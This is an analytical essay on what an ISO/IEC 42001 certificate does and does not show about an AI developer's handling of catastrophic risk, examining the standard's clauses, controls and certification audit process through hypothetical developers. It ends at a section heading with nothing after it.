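# What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows about a developer's catastrophic risk governance

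## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is and what it is asked to prove

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation can hire an outside firm to audit it against the standard, and the firm issues a certificate if the organisation passes. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy think tank CEPA, calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark" and says that Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic all hold a certificate.

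Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, writing that the certification "underscores our commitment to AI safety and responsible development" (Anthropic, 2025). The auditors certified Anthropic's AI management system (AIMS), not any of its models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a certificate as evidence of "a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks" and says it does not attest to the safety of any particular system. Building such a process does show some commitment to safety. It is less clear how much the process should reassure an outsider who worries about the worst outcomes.

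### Management systems and product tests

ISO (2023) defines a management system as the connected elements through which an organisation establishes its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. Those elements include the organisation's structure, roles, planning and operations. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, one cook might be responsible for the refrigerator, record its temperature each morning and have instructions for days when it runs warm. An auditor of the management system would read the log, talk to the cook and check whether anyone acted on the warm days. A product test would examine the food itself, for example by having a laboratory test a piece of chicken for salmonella. The auditor does not test the food, although a good log makes it more likely to be safe.

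ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* lists management-system standards for fields as varied as quality management, adventure tourism and sustainable cocoa, and ISO/IEC 42001 shares a common structure with many of them. Product certification, by contrast, verifies that a product meets requirements set by contracts, regulations or specifications, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). For AI, the closest equivalent to laboratory testing of a product is an assessment of a single system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, which works like a long questionnaire. Assessors go through one AI application step by step, gather evidence about its technical properties, and use that evidence to justify a judgement on whether the application is trustworthy.

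Real accidents can involve both kinds of failure. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed pullover with the pedestrian still underneath. According to *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), the car lacked adequate information about where the pedestrian was, its control software chose an unsafe response, and remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also found fault with the company's communication and incident reporting. A test of the car might have exposed the software's behaviour, and an audit of the company might have exposed the weak reporting, but either one alone would probably have missed the other problem.

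The organisational approach has an advantage for AI because a management system carries over from one model to the next, while a test result applies only to one version of one model. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, says a certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits (shorter checks between the full ones), and a leading developer may release many models in that time. The drawback is that the standard is general, because ISO and IEC wrote it for organisations of any size and type that provide or use AI. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), both of the auditing firm Schellman, report in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that law firms and advertising agencies have adopted it, as have developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day). Requirements that all of these organisations can meet are unlikely to specify how to test whether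 a model can help with nerve agents.

### From standard to certificate

Three kinds of organisation stand behind an accredited certificate, and each does a different job.

The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence prepared ISO/IEC 42001, but the two organisations play no part in certification. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is wrong.

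The organisation that wants a certificate chooses a certification body, usually a private firm, to carry out the audit. Anthropic's was Schellman Compliance. The auditors compare the organisation's management system with the standard's requirements. ISO calls meeting a requirement "conformity", and a certificate is a statement of conformity for a stated scope. Manimbo and Sigman stress that the client certifies "a very explicit scope", which names its role (developer, provider or user of AI) and the AI systems included. Two certificates against the same standard can therefore cover quite different things.

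An accreditation body checks the certification body. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited Schellman. Bologa reports for CEPA that UKAS, ANAB's British counterpart, accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026, making it the first certification body accredited under the UKAS scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to those who certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 was published only in 2025, after Schellman had issued Anthropic's certificate. Accreditation is optional, so a certificate alone does not show that its issuer is accredited. ISO advises buyers to look for accreditation but adds that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. An international association, Global Accreditation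 Cooperation Incorporated, now coordinates the national accreditation bodies. It took over that role from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ceased operations on 1 January 2026.

The accreditation body checks against a written standard whether Schellman audits competently and impartially, and Schellman checks whether Anthropic's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Both companies can pass these checks without anyone outside Anthropic having tested a model.

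This limit is written into the rules for certifiers, which India's accreditation body reproduces in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). An AIMS certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certified client may not put the certification mark on a product, or use it in any way that might suggest that the product itself conforms. Schellman sets similar terms for its own clients. Its *ISO 27001 Certification Marketing Guidelines*, written for the older information security standard, forbid clients to imply that Schellman certifies "a product, service, or process". Anthropic's announcement correctly identifies what was certified as "our AI management system". Readers might be misled if that is then described as "AI safety", a phrase that most people take to be about models.

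### Catastrophic risk and frontier safety frameworks

Many of the problems an AI management system deals with are serious but ordinary, such as biased decisions, leaked data, or a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Its usual sources are AI help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and operators losing control of an AI system. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

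Leading developers set out their plans for such risks in frontier safety frameworks, their own published policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force in January 2025 had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model could significantly help people with only a basic scientific background to make or use them, Anthropic was to protect the model more strongly against theft and add stronger barriers to misuse before deploying it. To find out whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a developer runs dangerous-capability tests, which examine what someone who means harm could do with the model. Such policies began as voluntary commitments, but SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, now includes safety frameworks among its requirements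 for frontier developers, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records.

A developer sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, while ISO and IEC set the requirements for the certificate, which apply equally to an advertising agency. A developer can make its framework one of the policies in its AI management system (AIMS), where an auditor may come across it. Anthropic described its certification as building on earlier work that included its Responsible Scaling Policy. But an outsider cannot tell from the word "certified" whether any auditor compared the developer's conduct with its framework, much less whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

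### Four claims about one rule

Suppose a developer has a rule that, before it releases a model, a team must test the model for dangerous capabilities and a named executive must sign off on the results. Someone who learns that this developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might conclude any of four things.

The most modest conclusion is that the process exists. The rule is written in a document that names the team and the executive, and the people concerned know about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the standard in about these terms, as one that "audits whether management processes exist". Even this is worth something, because a company with no rule has nobody to blame for skipping the tests and no set point when anyone must decide.

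A stronger conclusion is that staff follow the process. This would mean, for example, that every model released in the past year has a test report that the executive signed before launch. Dated records can largely show whether this happened, but a practice can meet a requirement and still be weak. Surve and colleagues tried to measure this difference. They broke the main clauses of the standard into 159 audit questions and applied their method to an invented company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They assessed whether each practice conformed and scored how well the company documented, carried out, monitored and improved it, and how well it connected with the rest of the system. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed, but only 34.3% of those reached the method's basic "High-assurance" category. Other definitions of the category gave shares from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company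 is imaginary and the researchers chose the scale, these figures cannot be used to predict how real certificate holders would score. They do illustrate how an organisation could do well in an audit even if many of its practices only just pass.

The next conclusion is that the process can meet the developer's own objectives. Suppose the developer aims to release no model that would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The team might run its tests faithfully before every launch and still be unable to meet that aim, because it has two days for work that needs three weeks, or because its test is a multiple-choice quiz that reveals little about practical help. An auditor would have to judge whether the process is adequate for the aim, but the developer chooses the aim. In the standard's definitions, ISO describes AI objectives as "set by the organization". It defines effectiveness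 as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results, so a developer with a modest aim can be fully effective.

A process is adequate if its safeguards are enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, by a standard that the developer did not set alone. The rule about tests and signatures could pass every earlier check and still be inadequate. The developer might test for biological weapons but not cyberattacks, or the executive might be allowed to sign however bad the results are. The rule may also apply too late, since it requires tests only before release and developers use new models internally well before that. Bodkin and colleagues point to recent high-profile incidents with models that the public could not yet use, and conclude that requirements tied to public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research. An auditor who sees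 a signature on every release form would find nothing wrong, because the developer never promised to test any earlier.

ISO's account of certification covers three of these four claims. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), certification independently demonstrates that a management system conforms to specified requirements, "is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives", and "is effectively implemented". Roughly, this means that the process exists, it can do what the developer wants, and people carry it out. ISO claims more for certification than Bodkin and colleagues do, and which account is more accurate depends on what auditors do in practice. Neither account covers adequacy, partly because, as Dhiman explains, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

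A developer could also have excellent safeguards without a certificate, though outsiders would have a harder time finding out, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence of poor safeguards. How much a certificate shows depends on the evidence behind it, which includes the wording of the standard, the rules for auditors, the scope of actual certificates and the record of the companies that hold them. Each kind of evidence has to be checked against all four claims, because good evidence that a developer follows its testing rule may be no evidence that the rule is enough.

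## What the standard requires and what it leaves to the developer

An auditor can fault a developer for breaking a requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 or a rule in the developer's own management system. If neither covers a danger, the auditor has no grounds for a finding, so the wording of the standard limits what a certificate can show. The standard, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is fairly short, with 16 pages of main clauses and 34 pages of annexes. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and CEN, the European standards committee, approved it without modification in March 2026.

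### The shared skeleton

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Dhiman notes that ISO 9001 (on quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (on information security) share this structure. ISO calls it the harmonized structure, but it has an older nickname, Annex SL, after the part of the ISO and IEC procedural rules that contains it.

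ISO/IEC (2021) requires every committee that writes requirements for a management system to use the same clause numbers, titles, core text and basic definitions. A committee may add material on its own subject, but it must justify any departure from the common text. This is meant to make the standards compatible, so that a company that wants certificates for both information security and AI can run one "integrated" management system with one programme of internal audits. ISO/IEC 42001 is so general partly because the common text deals with things that a hospital and a steelworks both have, such as policies, records and staff with defined duties.

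Annex SL also bars a management-system standard from including specifications for the organisation's products or services, methods for testing them, or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)". A standard for restaurants could therefore require a restaurant to decide how much salmonella in a portion of chicken is too much, and to act on that decision, but it could not set the limit or prescribe the laboratory test. A developer's AI model is also a product, so ISO/IEC 42001 probably could not have included a maximum score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, or a set way of running such a test, however dangerous the committee thought the models were. ISO (2026) told its committees that a single new rulebook would replace the old one from 5 October 2026, well after ISO and IEC had published the AI standard.

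### Drawing the boundary

Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to determine which internal and external issues affect its AI management system, what its AI systems are for, and what role it plays in relation to them. Roles include producer (which covers developers), provider, customer and partner. According to a note, the role can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. A frontier developer would normally be both a producer and a provider. If it sought certification only as a customer, for the AI tools its staff use in the office, it could hold a valid certificate that had almost nothing to do with the models it develops.

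The standard requires every organisation, from law firms to model developers, to consider one named issue: "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." ISO has been adding such wording to its management-system standards to support its climate action plan, and its draft guide for standards writers, *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, continues the effort. So the rules on generality do not prevent ISO from making every certified organisation consider a named global danger, even if the organisation only has to decide whether the danger is relevant. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent sentence about AI-aided weapons.

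Clause 4.2 concerns "interested parties", which the standard defines broadly enough to include anyone a decision could affect. For a frontier model's worst risks, that includes almost everyone. But the organisation determines which parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address.

The organisation also sets the boundaries of its management system under clause 4.3. If the scope covers only part of a company, the standard defines "organization" as that part and "top management" as the people who run it. A developer could include its commercial chat product and exclude its research models. The head of the product division might then count as top management, and the risk clauses would not apply to an unreleased model that researchers were already using for their own work.

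### How a developer judges its own risks

Most of what bears on catastrophic risk is in clause 6, on planning. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to have risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but sets no maximum level of risk and gives no example of a risk that every organisation must refuse. A note leaves it to the organisation to adopt "a vision of risk adapted to its context". The guidance on AI policies in the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists factors that should inform the policy, including the level of risk that the AI systems pose, but also business strategy and the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take.

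The standard limits a developer's choice of risk criteria in two ways. Criteria that accepted every risk would not distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so the developer has to class something as unacceptable. Clause 5.2 also requires its AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones. A developer could satisfy both conditions and still accept a good deal of catastrophic risk wherever the law has not set a limit.

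Clause 6.1.2 requires the developer to identify risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives and assess the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. The developer must then estimate how likely those consequences are, where applicable, assign each risk a level and compare that level with its risk criteria. The process must be designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. This is one of the few places where the standard requires the work to be of a certain quality as well as to exist. An auditor who knew the subject could use this requirement to challenge a test as weak as a multiple-choice quiz.

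Clause 6.1.3 then requires the developer to choose how to treat each risk, select controls and write a treatment plan. "Designated management" must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. No regulator or outside expert has to agree. The developer designates the manager, and the clause does not prevent it from choosing the executive responsible for launching the product.

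Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, is the part of the standard closest to catastrophic risk. A developer must have a process for assessing what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, and the assessment must cover "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. A developer whose published frontier safety framework addresses the use of its models to help make biological weapons can hardly call that misuse unforeseeable. The process must cover the consequences of developing AI systems as well as providing them, so the clause can apply to a model before release, as long as the model is within the scope.

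The developer must then "consider" the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, but it is unclear how much this requires. The *ISO Clarification of Intent Table* (2022), from the American quality association ASQ, interprets similar wording in ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. It says that an organisation that must consider certain issues does not necessarily have to address them in its management system, while one that must take obligations into account does. If the same distinction holds in ISO/IEC 42001, the weak point is the step from impact assessment to risk assessment, because the developer need only consider what its impact assessment found, whereas it must take the results of its risk assessment into account when it plans treatment. It could record that a model might help someone cause mass casualties, consider this, and still rate the risk as low.

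### Carrying out the plan and checking it

Clause 8 requires the developer to carry out these plans. The developer must assess risks and impacts at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. The standard does not define "significant change". A new frontier model would surely qualify, but a series of modest updates might be harder to classify. The developer must also implement its treatment plan, verify that the plan works, revise any treatment that does not, and keep records of the results. The claim that staff follow the process rests on these requirements, because each leaves dated evidence.

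Clause 9.2 requires the developer to conduct internal audits of its management system, using auditors chosen to ensure impartiality. They check the system against ISO/IEC 42001 and the developer's own requirements for it. The developer's own requirements may matter more for catastrophic risk. If the developer makes its frontier safety framework part of the management system, breaking a promise in the framework becomes a nonconformity, an auditor's finding that a requirement is not met. Auditors may never raise the same broken promise if the framework is a separate public document.

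Clause 9.3 also requires top management to review the management system's "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness". They must consider audit results, nonconformities and changes in what interested parties expect, and record their decisions. The developer's own leaders judge adequacy, and the clause gives them no external measure to judge it by, so the review requirement does not show that the certificate covers adequacy.

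Clause 10.2 applies when a developer fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity. The developer must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and confirm that the fix worked. If a user came close to making a weapon with a model's help but the developer had met every requirement, clause 10.2 would not require an investigation. Clause 8.3 would still require the developer to revise a risk treatment that had proved ineffective.

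### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, from AI policies to customer relations. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and most of those in Annex A require the organisation to define, document or assess something. An organisation does not have to use all of them. It decides which controls it needs based on its own risks, then checks its list against Annex A for omissions, and designs further controls if Annex A is not enough.

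The developer produces a statement of applicability (SoA), which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some controls and excluding others. According to ISO/IEC, a developer can exclude a control because the risk assessment found it unnecessary, or because no law or other external requirement calls for it. The exclusion may apply to the whole organisation or to a single AI system. The SoA is therefore only as good as the risk assessment, since a developer that has underrated a risk can cite the low rating as its reason for leaving out the control.

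Excluding a control matters less if a compulsory clause imposes a similar requirement. Control A.5.5 requires an organisation to assess and document the potential effects of its AI systems on society throughout their life cycle. A developer would gain little by excluding it, because clause 6.1.4 already requires an assessment of consequences for societies. Other controls have no equivalent in the compulsory clauses. One is A.3.3, which calls for a process by which people can report concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with power to investigate, and protection from reprisals. An engineer who believes that a colleague has misreported a dangerous-capability test would need such a process, but a developer that could justify excluding the control could be certified without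 one.

Two controls concern the decision to release a system. Under A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, a developer defines how it will test the system and specifies criteria. Under A.6.2.5, it ensures that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", which is the closest the standard comes to a release gate. The developer decides which requirements are appropriate. The guidance suggests test results, performance targets and management sign-offs, all of which would suit a dangerous-capability test well. If a system fails its criteria, the guidance advises the developer to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which it can do while still releasing the system.

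Control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users. Users are the right people to tell about a data leak or a faulty update, but if thieves copied the weights of a powerful model, the people most at risk might never have used it. The guidance includes a reminder that the law may require organisations to notify authorities, but the control itself covers only communication with users.

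All of this guidance comes from Annex B, which is labelled "normative" but uses "should", ISO's word for recommendations, rather than "shall", its word for requirements. Organisations do not have to justify in the SoA which parts of the guidance they followed. So an outsider who learns that a developer has adopted the control on reporting concerns still does not know whether its staff can report anonymously.

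Two companion documents could improve a developer's assessments, but neither adds a requirement, since the only outside document that ISO/IEC 42001 makes binding is ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general approach to risk management to AI. Notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to it for advice on deciding how much risk to take, more detail on sources of risk, and ways to analyse effects on individuals and societies as part of a wider risk process. ISO/IEC 42005, as Dhiman explains, elaborates on impact assessment.

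### What the text does not mention

Neither the clauses nor the annexes mention weapons, dangerous capabilities or loss of control of an AI system. The standard sets no threshold at which a developer must stop training a model or refuse to release it, and no limit on the risk a developer may accept. Some passages cover related subjects. National security appears among the examples of societal impact, alongside political misinformation and criminal justice. "Controllability" appears beside usability in a list of things to consider when designing development processes. The guidance recognises that malfunctions can kill people and gives self-driving cars as an example. Annex C lists potential sources of risk, including complex environments, poor explainability, high levels of automation, bad data and faulty hardware, but it does not list deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended.

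The rule against performance limits probably explains why the standard has no thresholds, but not why it omits catastrophic risk, since the committee could have added biological weapons to its examples of misuse without setting any limit. A likelier reason is that the committee was writing for ordinary businesses. *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, written by Adams for the British Standards Institution, lists the risks that early adopters wanted to control: bias, poor explainability, blind trust in outputs, hallucination, intellectual property and leaks of commercial data. The adopters also said that controls should reflect the organisation's appetite for risk, and that some systems need none. Most frontier developers would presumably give a different list, so this is weak evidence about them. But it suggests that an organisation can work through the risk clauses in good faith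 without considering a catastrophe.

The standard's general requirements can be read to cover catastrophic risks, even though it never names one. It defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", which excludes almost nothing. A developer must assess consequences for societies, including those of foreseeable misuse, and clause 6.1.3 requires it to identify further controls if those in Annex A are not enough. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but its impact assessment covered only bias and privacy. An auditor who saw the test results and the assessment could reasonably record a nonconformity with clause 6.1.4. On this reading, a certified developer is not allowed to ignore a catastrophic risk it knows about.

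Clause 4.2 lets the organisation determine which requirements of interested parties it will address through the management system, so a developer could choose not to address a requirement that arises from industry custom. A supporter of this view could argue that such requirements exist, because ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. If leading developers customarily withheld models that crossed some threshold, the public could be said to have an implied requirement that others do the same.

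The reply works against developers who ignore risks they know about. It is weaker against a developer that never looked for them, because the standard does not require dangerous-capability tests, and an auditor would have to argue that a risk assessment without one could not be valid. How hard auditors press such points is a matter of audit practice. The reply does not work against a developer that has found the risk, recorded it and decided to accept it.

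### Two developers with the same finding

ISO 14001 has the same structure. Its introduction acknowledges that two organisations could therefore carry out similar activities with different technologies and environmental goals, "yet both can conform" (ISO, 2015). A factory that aims to halve its emissions and one that aims to cut them by 2% can both hold the certificate. ISO's *Environmental management systems*, the final draft of the 2026 edition, repeats the 2015 passage and warns that adopting the standard does not guarantee optimal environmental outcomes.

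The same can happen with AI. Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable new models. Both include their models in the scope of their management systems and run the same tests. Each finds that its model gives people with little training real help towards making a biological weapon. Alder's risk criteria require a halt until new safeguards have removed most of that help. Birch's criteria allow release as long as the company monitors how people use the model.

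| Clause | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | Treats the risk as unacceptable and requires a halt | Treats the risk as acceptable with monitoring |
| 6.1.4, impact assessment | Records the possible harm to society from misuse | Records the same harm |
| 6.1.2, risk assessment | Compares the finding with its criteria and concludes that it must stop | Compares the finding with its criteria and concludes that it may go ahead |
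| 6.1.3, risk treatment and SoA | Plans to withhold the model; lists a halt among its necessary controls | Plans to scan for suspicious requests and ban offenders; lists monitoring among its necessary controls; a designated manager accepts the remaining risk |
| 8, operation | Withholds the model and keeps the records | Releases the model, runs the monitoring and verifies that it works as planned |
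| 9, internal audit and review | Auditors confirm that the halt is in force | Auditors confirm that the monitoring is in force |
| 10, corrective action | Has no broken requirement to correct | Has no broken requirement to correct |

Both companies can conform to every clause in the table. They differ in the first row, where the standard requires each company to have criteria but lets it decide what they are. In the remaining rows, each company acts consistently with the criteria it chose. An auditor who considered Birch's criteria reckless would need a requirement to cite against them, and none of the clauses sets a maximum level of risk. Developers, governments and researchers have not agreed on one either.

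Birch could still breach the standard in several ways. It would breach clause 6.1.4 if it left the weapons finding out of its impact assessment, and clause 6.1.3 if no designated manager had accepted the remaining risk. It would breach clause 8.3 if it launched before the monitoring was running, because it would not have carried out its treatment plan, or if it changed nothing after learning that the monitoring missed most suspicious requests. It would breach clauses 8.2 and 8.4 if it later made the model much more capable and did not repeat its assessments. A careless company might well break one of these requirements.

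If Alder released its model while its halt was in force, it would break its own treatment plan, and an auditor should record a nonconformity. Birch could release an equally dangerous model without receiving one. The stricter company therefore risks more audit findings, which gives it some incentive to write looser criteria or to keep its strictest promises out of the management system.

Alder's leaders could also relax the criteria a month before launch, release the model and still conform to the standard if they documented the change, redid the comparison and had a manager accept the remaining risk. Clause 6.3 requires an organisation to make changes to its management system "in a planned manner", and the guidance on AI policies recommends a process for exceptions. The standard would at least require somebody to sign for the decision and a record to be kept, which could matter a great deal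 to an investigator afterwards.

Alder and Birch could hold certificates with identical wording, and an outsider would then have trouble telling which of them would halt. The standard requires a developer to make its AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and the developer may share the results of an impact assessment where it thinks that suitable. It does not have to publish its risk criteria, so the outsider would have to look for them elsewhere, most likely in each company's frontier safety framework.

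## How certification auditors work and what they test

The standard's wording determines what an auditor could object to, but whether an auditor would notice a problem and pursue it depends on the rules for certification bodies. The general rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015). The extra rules for AI are in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). NABCB's checklist reproduces most of both.

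### Applying and agreeing the scope

Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer that releases a risky model and monitors how people use it, wants a certificate. It applies to a certification body and states the scope it wants. It must also describe its sites, processes, staff and legal obligations, list any outsourced work that could affect conformity, and name any consultant who helped build its management system. The certification body checks that its own staff are competent to do the work, then accepts or declines the application. If it declines, it must explain why.

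Birch proposes the scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 gives the certifier some power to challenge a misleading one. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" and that Birch's risk assessment covers the points where certified activities depend on uncertified ones. If Birch certified its chat product but left out the team that trains the underlying model, the auditors should expect the risk assessment to cover that dependence. They would have weaker grounds for insisting that Birch include a separate research model that the product never uses.

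*Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), by the certifier ISOQAR, advises clients to write a scope statement that shows these choices and refers to the statement of applicability (SoA).

The certifier and the client then plan the visit together. LRQA, another certifier, promises in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* to agree with the client on the dates, the audit team, the length of the visit and the parts of the business the auditors will see. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to name its auditors early enough for the client to object to any of them. A guide, usually from the client's staff, accompanies each auditor but may not interfere with the audit.

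Staff therefore know when an ordinary certification audit will take place, just as the cook in the restaurant would know which day the auditor was coming to read the refrigerator log. Advance notice undermines an audit of records less than an inspection of a kitchen, because staff can clean a kitchen in a week more easily than they can fake a year of dated entries. But it does give them time to rehearse their answers.

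### Stage one: documents and readiness

The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors study the design of the management system, including Birch's AI policy, its risk assessment and the measures it has chosen. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9*, a summary of the process rules by the accreditation body IAS, auditors also check whether the client understands the standard, gather information about its sites and legal duties, and evaluate whether it is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews.

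Stage one typically takes one or two days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The auditors write a report and point out anything that could count as a nonconformity in stage two. They must also tell Birch what kinds of records they may want to examine next.

Before scheduling stage two, the certifier has to consider how long Birch needs to resolve these concerns, and it may postpone or cancel stage two if the problems are serious. The audit therefore partly prepares the client to pass. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve companies, and many real improvements probably happen between the two stages. But a pass is better evidence of what Birch could fix after a warning than of how it operated before the audit.

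### Stage two: practice

In stage two, the auditors check whether Birch does what its documents describe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to evaluate how effectively Birch has implemented its system and to confirm that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". If Birch's rules require a team to test each model for dangerous capabilities and an executive to sign the results, the auditors can hold Birch to those rules.

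Auditors must, at a minimum, conduct interviews, observe work, and review documents and records. An auditor might ask a member of the testing team what happens when a model fails, watch the team set up a test, and compare the dates on test reports with launch dates. According to the IAS summary, stage two also covers monitoring against key targets, control of day-to-day operations, internal audit, and management's responsibility for its policies. The rules allow other methods but do not require auditors to test a model themselves.

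Auditors look at samples, so ISO/IEC warns in a note that an audit "is not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements", and the audit report must carry a disclaimer to the same effect. How much an audit could miss depends on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose Birch made 40 releases in a year, counting minor updates, and skipped the tests for two of them. An auditor who picked five releases at random would have a 76% chance of missing both. With ten releases, the chance would still be 56%.

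Auditors can, however, choose their sample instead of drawing it at random. A sensible auditor would begin with Birch's most capable models, of which there may be only three or four a year. An audit can therefore give quite good evidence that staff followed the rule for major launches, but it gives poorer evidence about a long series of small updates or about models that staff use internally and never launch.

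### Grading failures and deciding on the certificate

When auditors find a failure, they must tie it to a specific requirement and describe the evidence. They grade it as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors could grade a failure as major if there is significant doubt that the client has effective control of a process or that its products will meet specified requirements. Several minor failures to meet the same requirement could also justify a major grade, because together they could reveal a systemic problem.

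If Birch's executive signed one test report two days after launch, an auditor would probably grade that as minor. If the executive signed most of them late, the auditor could reasonably upgrade the finding to major, because the signature would no longer work as a control. Skipping the tests for two releases looks major from the start. The grade depends on what the failure shows about the system rather than how much harm it could have done, so a single missed check on an exceptionally dangerous model might look like an isolated lapse.

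Auditors may not classify a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", a milder finding that requires no correction. If Birch and the audit team cannot agree on a finding, the team must record the disagreement and refer it to the certification body.

The auditors recommend whether to grant a certificate, but someone else at the certification body decides. Before granting one, the certification body must verify that Birch has corrected every major nonconformity. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage two, it must repeat that stage. For minor nonconformities, it need only accept Birch's plan for correcting them, so Birch can receive a certificate before it has fixed every known failure.

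### Three years of surveillance

If the certification body granted Birch a three-year certificate in March 2027, the first surveillance audit would have to take place by March 2028. A second would follow in 2029, and Birch would need to pass a recertification audit before the certificate expired in March 2030.

Surveillance audits do not have to cover the whole management system, but each must cover internal audits and management reviews, earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes, operational control, and progress towards the client's objectives. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt its surveillance programme to issues with the client's AI systems and to justify the programme it chooses. If the auditors find nothing major, the certifier can keep the certificate in force based on their team leader's favourable conclusion, without a review by the independent decision-maker.

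Between visits, the certifier depends heavily on what the client reports. Birch must tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, departures of key managers or technical staff, and major changes to processes, but not new models. Birch could argue that developing a far more capable model under the same procedures had not changed the management system, so the auditors might first hear of the model months after its release.

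The recertification audit covers the whole system again, including its effectiveness and the results of earlier surveillance. Birch must correct any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires. If it misses that date, it has six months to complete the outstanding work. Otherwise, the certifier must repeat at least stage two.

A certification body can also carry out special audits. Some are routine, such as a visit to decide whether to extend the certificate's scope. Others are the closest the process comes to surprise inspections, and can happen at short notice or with no notice when the certifier wants to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. Anyone, including an employee, can complain about a certified company, and the certifier must consider what a relevant complaint implies about how well the management system works. The rules set no minimum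 number of special audits, so a certified developer might never receive one.

The main penalty is suspension, which a certification body must impose if, for example, the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements or refuses to allow audits at the required intervals. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the client does not resolve the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

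The certifier can narrow a certificate's scope to exclude only the parts that fail. If Birch's research division persistently broke the rules while its chat business followed them, Birch could keep a valid certificate for the chat business alone. That certificate would be accurate, but an outsider who did not compare the old and new scope statements would not know that the research division had been removed.

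### Achieving objectives and controlling catastrophic risk

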